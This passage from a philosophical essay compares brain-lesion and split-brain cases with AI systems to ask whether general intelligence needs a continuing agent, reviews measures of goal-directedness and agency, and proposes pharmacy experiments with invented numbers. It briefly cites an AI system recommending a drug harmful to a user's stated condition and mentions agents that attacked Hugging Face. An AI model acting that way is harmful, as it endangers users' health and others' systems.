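The tests may have missed a loss of general intelligence in patients like these, who seem to have lost only the ability to organise their actions. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) studied patients with frontal damage and superior IQs on the Wechsler scale, the test most often used in clinics. They had impairments of 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Fluid intelligence is the ability most closely related to the general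 factor, *g*.

If Duncan and colleagues are right, a high Wechsler IQ doesn't show that a patient's general ability has survived. EVR's IQ came from the Wechsler scale, and Loring and Meador give no score for him on a separate test of fluid intelligence. But researchers still disagree about the role of the frontal lobes. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* cites a study by Tranel and colleagues that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a test of reasoning about patterns.

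Later work suggests that a loss of fluid intelligence explains some of these patients' failures but not others. Roca, Parr and colleagues, in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that this loss entirely accounts for poor card sorting. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, compared 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain to 30 people without brain damage. In their "Hotel" task, people had nine minutes for three sorting jobs, none of which they could finish, and were told to spend as much time as possible on each. The ideal was therefore three minutes per job, and the score was the total seconds by which a person's times differed from that. Someone who split the time equally between two jobs and never started the third would score 90 + 90 + 180 = 360.

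| Measure | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (IQ) | 96 | 107 |
| Hotel task: difference from ideal times | 335 seconds | 158 seconds |
| Wrong answers about everyday situations | 17% | 12% |
| Time to answer those questions | 10.5 seconds | 7.0 seconds |

The patients' average on the Hotel task was close to the score for ignoring one job altogether. After Smith and colleagues adjusted for fluid intelligence, the differences on the other three measures remained statistically significant. So organising several jobs requires something that tests of fluid intelligence don't measure, even if many patients have lost both this and fluid intelligence.

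The patients who did badly had damage in many different places, and those who did badly at one of these tasks didn't reliably do badly at the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. With only 32 patients, they could have missed a moderate correlation between the tasks, but their results don't support the idea that the patients failed because of damage to a single part of the brain that keeps track of the whole project. A Kantian can accept this, because Korsgaard's unified agent is a person who settles conflicts, not a part of the brain.

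### K.C. and the value of the future

K.C. lost a different kind of continuity. After a motorcycle accident, he couldn't recall any specific event from his past. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) reports that he described a mental "blankness" when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future. Yet he still knew facts about himself and the world. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who reported the case in 1985, inferred that people need to be able to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

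K.C. could still weigh future rewards against present ones. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, measured how much less he valued a reward when he had to wait for it. For example, someone who finds £80 now and £100 in six months equally attractive has discounted the later reward by a fifth. K.C. discounted future rewards systematically, and by amounts within the range for people without amnesia. Their follow-up, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, notes that other people with amnesia don't discount unusually steeply either.

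This counts against the idea that people can value their future only by picturing themselves in it. But picturing the future can still affect their choices. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes a study in which people imagined spending a future reward. Doing so made healthy people more willing to wait for the money, but had no such effect on people with amnesia.

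The choices in these experiments also made few demands on memory. K.C. didn't have to remember why he wanted the money or carry out a plan to get it. People with damage to the hippocampus, which K.C.'s accident had also injured, do worse when they have to learn from experience. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a gambling test in which these patients repeatedly chose cards from several decks. They never came to prefer the decks that paid best, even with no delay between choices.

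K.C. had therefore kept part of a standpoint, including general beliefs and a fairly normal attitude to waiting, but could no longer remember the events that led to his commitments. If he had promised the surgeons their saline in May, he couldn't have recalled doing so in July. He would have needed a record explaining the promise and a reminder to look at it at the right time. With that help, his ability to weigh later benefits might have been enough for him to keep the promise sensibly. The experiments didn't test this, but they make it more plausible that written records can replace some of what memory contributes to a long task.

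Someone with K.C.'s amnesia would probably also lose points for memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. That person would then fall short of their standard for AGI, although few people would say such a person had no general intelligence.

### One subject or two after split-brain surgery

Unlike EVR and K.C., who had trouble connecting one moment with another, split-brain patients have trouble combining information at a single moment. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what the person sees on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. Usually only the left half can speak.

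Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began to test split-brain patients in the 1960s. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews their findings. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said nothing had been there, but could pick it out with the left hand. A patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't explain why. In another experiment, researchers showed him a digit on the left. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he said the right number. It looked as if one half of his brain was helping the other to guess, though de Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known the answer and had trouble saying it.

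Outside the laboratory, however, these patients seemed ordinary and said they felt unchanged. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported more unity in the laboratory too than the classic findings suggest. Their patient could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in view, with either hand or by speech. The patient was better at matching pictures on the left and at naming them on the right. On the classic account, the left hand should also have done better with things on the left, and speech with things on the right, but the way the patient responded made no difference. The patient's perception seemed to be divided, but not the control of responses.

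Pinto is one of the twelve researchers who wrote the 2020 review, and some of the others explain his results differently. They discuss three possible explanations, which could all be partly right:

- Deeper connections that the surgeons left intact carry some information between the halves.
- Each half has some control over the arm on its own side.
- One half gives the other subtle cues, for instance by moving the eyes or tensing a muscle in the face.

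The third explanation describes something like instances of a language model coordinating by sending each other messages. It also fits Korsgaard's point that the parts of a single body are under pressure to act together. But two subjects that share a body could feel that pressure and learn to cooperate, so coordinated behaviour can't show that there is only one subject.

*Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two things shown on opposite sides of his point of fixation, yet felt confident in his answers. He could combine information from the two sides if the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. This gives Kantians some support, because deliberate thought seems to have combined information that automatic perception had not. However, working slowly would also give each half of his brain more time to pick up cues from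 the other.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet show whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two. They suggest asking the patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner records each half of the brain separately. Two subjects choosing independently and at random would agree only a quarter of the time. Consistent disagreement would be good evidence for two subjects, but consistent agreement would be harder to interpret, because two subjects with the same upbringing and tastes might often make the same choice, as copies of one language model do.

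The review also considers answers between one and two, such as two subjects that share some of their experiences. But it is about consciousness, which is different from having a single standpoint, since two conscious subjects might keep the same promises and one conscious person can hold inconsistent beliefs. If these patients do have two subjects, a person can apparently get through an ordinary day without being a single subject, as long as the two cooperate well. If there is only one, a subject can survive the loss of its brain's main internal connection. Researchers haven't observed these patients' daily lives in much detail, so it isn't clear how well they would manage a job like running the pharmacy for a year.

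### From patients to machines

An injury shows what someone can still do without part of their brain, but not whether they could have learned to do it without that part. Loring and Meador describe two young adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, they couldn't give sensible answers to questions about social situations, presumably because they had never learned how people should behave. EVR may have needed his frontal lobes to develop the good judgement he kept after losing part of them. Likewise, an oracle might need agency only during training.

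Damaged tissue can also disrupt the healthy tissue around it. K.M., a man of 27, had become violent and developed severe epilepsy after a head injury at 16. Surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes, on both sides. His IQ then rose from 83 to 94, though part of the gain may have come from practice and a different version of the test. He became considerate and popular, found work and served in the army. A patient's failures can therefore come from damaged tissue that is still in place rather than from missing tissue, and a machine that never had the corresponding part wouldn't have the fault. Even if we knew what people need, a machine might not need the same things, because engineers can give software a perfect record of its promises or a reminder every minute.

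The evidence from famous cases also depends heavily on what observers choose to report. For about twenty years, doctors cited Gage as proof that a person could lose much of his frontal lobes without mental harm, because an eminent surgeon had declared him fully recovered. Fuller reports of how his behaviour had changed appeared only in 1868.

All these patients also remained living people, with needs and a lifetime of experience before or after the injury. Defenders of the organism view can say that the patients had kept what matters most, and Kantians can say that they still deliberated, however badly. So no patient can be a counterexample to either view in the way a competent machine could. Machines are also easier to study, because an engineer can remove a component, measure what changes and put it back. Fraile Navarro did this with the description of Paul, but nobody could restore EVR's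 frontal lobes to see whether he would become a good accountant again.

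## Tests that could separate the views

Experiments that remove part of a machine can settle only disagreements about what the machine will do. Some of the dispute about general intelligence is about what the words mean, so it helps to separate that part first.

### What remains without the words "intelligence" and "agent"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what a word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about where the man and the squirrel are at every moment, so distinguishing two meanings of "go round" resolves the dispute.

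Chalmers's "method of elimination" is a way to detect verbal disputes. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. If agreeing on that sentence would help settle the original argument, the argument was at least partly about the world. If they can't find such a sentence, the argument was probably verbal. Two pairs of opponents can get different results even when they argue over the same original sentence.

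Suppose Chen and colleagues argue with Will Conner, the Daily Nous commenter, about whether the oracle is generally intelligent, without using the words "intelligence" or "agent". They agree that the oracle answers questions expertly and that it won't mention the saline shortage unless someone asks. If they have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute is verbal. But they might still disagree about something an experiment could test, namely whether an oracle that receives the pharmacy's records and the same general question every morning would run the pharmacy as well as a system that forms its own aims.

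If a company switches models halfway through a surgeon's conversation, the question of how many agents the surgeon talked to is mostly about what "agent" means. Everyone can agree on which computers did the work, which models they ran and what text each model received. The remaining question is about behaviour, such as whether the new model will do what the old one said it would.

Kantians and people who would rely on written records can also state their disagreement without the banned words. A Kantian might claim that, with the same model and records, a pharmacy keeps its promises better if one continuing deliberator makes all the decisions. But counting saline bags could not test a claim like Keshet's, which is about responsibility.

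Chalmers allows one exception to his method. If a word expresses a very basic concept, banning it may leave people unable to state a real disagreement. He suggests that Kantians might see "free" as such a word, and they could say the same about "agent". Their dispute with everyone else would then be real even though nobody could state it without the word. But if the difference has no consequences that other words can describe, it can't explain why a machine would fail at a task.

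Questions about what a word means can also matter in practice. Aguilera Briones points out that regulations and contracts may take effect when a system counts as an AGI, so someone has to decide what the term means for those purposes. People find it harder to agree on a meaning because they use "intelligence" to praise a system as well as to describe it.

### Predictions for a year in the pharmacy

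Bakshi usefully proposes that general intelligence requires a property only if a system without it would fall short across a substantial class of domains. Bakshi also draws on law to explain what makes a system a participant in a rule-governed order rather than an instrument. To show that general intelligence requires such participation, one would have to identify the work that an instrument does badly.

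A purely performance-based definition makes no prediction about how a successful pharmacy system will be organised. The other positions do.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| An oracle is enough | With full records and a fixed daily question, an oracle does as well as a system with its own aims | It keeps missing problems that the records reveal, and better questions don't help |
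| Training for competence produces goals | As developers improve saline forecasters, the forecasters start steering the wards' orders | A forecaster matches the best agents' predictions without steering anyone |
| Limited systems need plans | A system that reconsiders every allocation runs out of time or breaks promises | It does as well as a planner on the same budget |
| Judgement needs a continuing deliberator | Fresh instances with full records settle conflicts worse than one continuing system | They settle conflicts equally well |
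| Only organisms can cope with an open environment | When the fridge fails, the system can't find new uses for ordinary objects to keep insulin cool | It improvises as well as experienced pharmacists |
| A collective is enough | Narrow specialists run the pharmacy although nothing decides for the whole group | They succeed only after one member starts settling their conflicts |

Several of these positions could be right at once. For example, a collective might run the pharmacy well because it follows stored plans. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, because the engineers might just have built a poor system.

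### A measure of goal-directedness

To test whether training produces goals, researchers need a way to detect them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

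MEG = the maximum, over all π* in Π, of the average of Σ [log π*(d) − log(1/k)]

- d is the option the system chose in one decision, and k is the number of options it had. The sum covers all its decisions.
- Π is a set of model decision-makers. For every possible level of success at the goal, it contains the one that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible.
- π*(d) is the probability that a model decision-maker gives to the system's choice, given what the system could observe.
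- The average is over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because its behaviour is just as closely tied to the cheese. A mouse that chooses at random has an MEG of 0.

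Any behaviour maximises some utility function, which was a problem for the coherence argument. MEG avoids this problem if the researcher defines the goal by outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and not by actions. But a system may then get a low score because the researcher chose the wrong outcomes and missed the one it pursues. If a system's own actions count as the outcome, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

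Reaching an easy goal also provides less evidence that a system is pursuing it. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a target on a small grid without going over a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the best possible agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. Its score stayed higher when they used whichever goal best fitted its behavior, since the agent kept heading for the nearest target squares. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system has no goal.

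MEG also adds up over decisions, so a system that makes 100 independent choices like the mouse's scores about 19. Comparing two systems therefore makes sense only on the same task. Computing MEG requires running alternative policies in the environment, which could take a lot of resources for something as complicated as a hospital. MEG depends only on behaviour, so it can help show whether a system pursues a goal, but not whether the system deliberates about it.

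### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This is the difference between the pharmacy's reorder switch, which keeps sending orders to a closed supplier, and a system that finds another supplier.

Their example is a mouse on ice that chooses left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse should start going left. The experimenter can also make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the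 ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. A language model's parameters are also fixed in ordinary use, but it can read that a supplier has closed and order from another, so it could pass the test without counting its training process as part of the agent.

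The method is less reliable at counting agents. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a common machine learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the rewards. They find two agents because the two parts have different aims, but a description with fewer variables gives only one. The method also wrongly counts a person and a robot as one agent when they share exactly the same aim. It could make the same mistake with a team of pharmacy instances that all wanted to prevent shortages, even if they had contradictory beliefs and had promised the same saline to different wards.

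### Agency and the observer's frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking each one:

- **Boundary:** when someone explores with a stick, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
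- **Source of action:** in a causal model, the answer depends on which variables the observer includes.
- **Goals:** a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C. The observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation:** a program that follows a fixed table reacts to its inputs, but it never changes the table. Either fact could settle whether it adapts.

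Together, these choices make up a frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof for later work. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency.

Abel and colleagues describe the choices of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames are more useful than others. For example, we can explain why the pharmacy keeps a promise after the hospital switches models only if we draw the boundary to include the log as well as the model. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

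Some results also stay the same in every frame. Observers in different frames can disagree about whether a train passenger is moving but still agree on whether two trains collided. Likewise, observers can disagree about where the pharmacy agent ends and still agree on how many bags the surgeons received. Anyone who claims that running a pharmacy requires an agent should therefore choose a frame before the experiment and measure results that don't depend on it.

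### The Narrative Continuity Test

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that the observable unit of agency is an episode of behaviour, not a single action. This is certainly true of promises, because nobody can tell from July's delivery alone whether it kept a promise from May. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, proposes criteria for whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time. A system must meet all five:

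- **Situated memory:** it keeps important facts, knows when it learned them, and recalls them when they matter. If a user mentions a food allergy in one session, the system takes account of it when planning meals four sessions later.
- **Goal persistence:** it keeps its declared aims until it completes or openly revises them, and puts accuracy and safety before pleasing the user.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** it notices its own contradictions, signals uncertainty and makes corrections that last.
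- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** it keeps a recognisable tone and consistent positions on facts and values, or explains why they have changed.
- **Persona and role continuity:** it keeps its declared identity, refuses requests outside its role and announces any change of role.

In one of Natangelo's examples, a user tells the system about an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The system recommends aspirin anyway. After the user objects, it recommends an antibiotic that carries a similar warning.

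Natangelo offers a conceptual framework without procedures or passing scores, so nobody can yet use it to rank systems. It also covers more than a long task requires. For example, the pharmacy system could be formal one day and chatty the next and still meet every commitment to the surgeons. The criteria for memory, goals and correction are more relevant, especially the requirement that a system record a revised goal as a new commitment.

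Natangelo also claims that larger models and longer contexts can't provide this continuity, because a language model has no lasting state between calls. On this view, a scaffold that feeds notes back to the model only appears to give it memory. But most of the criteria concern behaviour, and a system with good notes might meet them. If we rule out notes regardless of how the system behaves, the test can't show whether they are enough for continuity.

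### First proposal: remove the lasting state

The next three experiments are proposals, and their numbers are invented. In the first, three versions of a system each run the same simulated hospital pharmacy for a year, using the same model, tools and amount of computation.

In the continuing version, one thread runs all year and has as much of its history as the model can use, plus a written record of facts, plans, promises and reasons. In the records version, a fresh instance takes over every hour and receives only the written record and the current stock and orders. The control also uses a fresh instance every hour, but without the record.

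During the year, the system makes 40 promises. For 20 of them, something later happens that justifies a change, such as a manufacturer recovering early. For the other 20, someone just repeats a request or changes the subject. Pharmacists decide before the experiment what the system should do in each case, and the score is the percentage it gets right. A system that kept every promise would score 50%.

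If the records version matched the continuing version and the control did much worse, that would count against the view that long tasks need a continuing agent. If the records version did much worse than the continuing version even though its record contained everything it needed, that would count against the view that records are enough. If the control did as well as the others, the task would not have required continuity, and the experiment would need a harder task.

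One simulated year wouldn't be enough. With 40 promises, the difference between 85% and 75% is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9 points. With 400, the standard error falls to about 3 points if the outcomes are independent.

The main confound is the quality of the record. The records version might fail because nobody wrote down why the surgeons needed the saline. The experimenters should check each mistake, add any missing fact and run the case again. Two studies came close to this design. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison used one model with two harnesses, and Fraile Navarro's study removed and restored Paul's description. But neither measured whether a system kept its promises for months.

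### Second proposal: give a team conflicting aims

This test compares a single agent with a team of three instances on the same total budget. The single agent handles purchasing, surgery and chemotherapy. In the team, each instance has one of these jobs, with its own aim and memory, and the instances can exchange messages. For three simulated months, the pharmacy has enough saline for everyone. Then a regulator bans the saline substitute, leaving too little fluid for both surgery and chemotherapy.

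As a control, both systems also run a version of the test without the ban. This separates the drop in performance caused by the conflict from the drop that ordinarily comes with teamwork. The outcome measure is the number of treatments the hospital has to postpone, weighted by urgency on a scale that doctors set in advance.

| | No ban | Ban | Extra postponements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10 | 30 | 20 |
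| Team, possible result A | 14 | 34 | 20 |
| Team, possible result B | 14 | 50 | 36 |

Result A would count against the view that conflicts need a single deliberator, because the ban hurts the team no more than it hurts the single agent. Result B would count against the view that a collective can do without one, especially if the team improved once the experimenters let one instance make binding decisions. The team might also appoint a coordinator on its own, so both sides should agree beforehand on whether that would still count as a team without a single deliberator.

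The main confound is that copies of one model may agree because they are similar, without having any way to settle a real disagreement. The experimenters could control for this by repeating the test with different models or giving the instances different information. METR investigated a related case, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody gave a single agent the same task and budget for comparison.

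### Third proposal: copy an agent after it makes a promise

In this experiment, the system promises 250 bags of saline to either the surgeons or the cancer ward, and a coin toss decides which. The experimenters copy the system's entire state, including the model's stored intermediate results, and run each copy separately. One copy does ordinary work. Another receives a good reason to change the allocation. A third receives the same request for the bags ten times without any new reason, and a fourth receives an instruction to adopt a different persona. As a control, the experimenters run a copy made just before the promise.

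The test measures how much the promise changes the final allocation. Suppose the surgeons get the bags in 90% of runs when the system promised them to the surgeons, and in 30% when it promised them to the cancer ward. The effect is 60 percentage points. If the figures were 90% and 85%, the system would look reliable to the surgeons, but the promise would have made almost no difference. Randomly assigning the promise therefore helps to distinguish keeping a commitment from making the same choice for another reason.

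If the effect survived repeated requests and the new persona but disappeared when the model was given good reasons, this would count against the view that a language model has no standpoint that lasts beyond the moment. If a new persona removed the effect while the promise was still in the transcript, this would count against the view that the whole conversation has a lasting standpoint. Hägele and colleagues gave separate instances the same task many times, which is a related test, but those instances didn't start with a shared promise.

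The main confound is that the promise remains in the text, so the model may keep it only because it was trained to continue text consistently. To check this, the experimenters could give other branches the same information in a note that attributes the promise to a previous pharmacy system. If these branches kept the promise just as reliably and revised it for the same reasons, it would be hard to argue that good performance depends on a system treating the promise as its own. If they kept it much less reliably, even when told clearly that it still bound the hospital, Kantians would have evidence that treating a promise as one's own improves performance.
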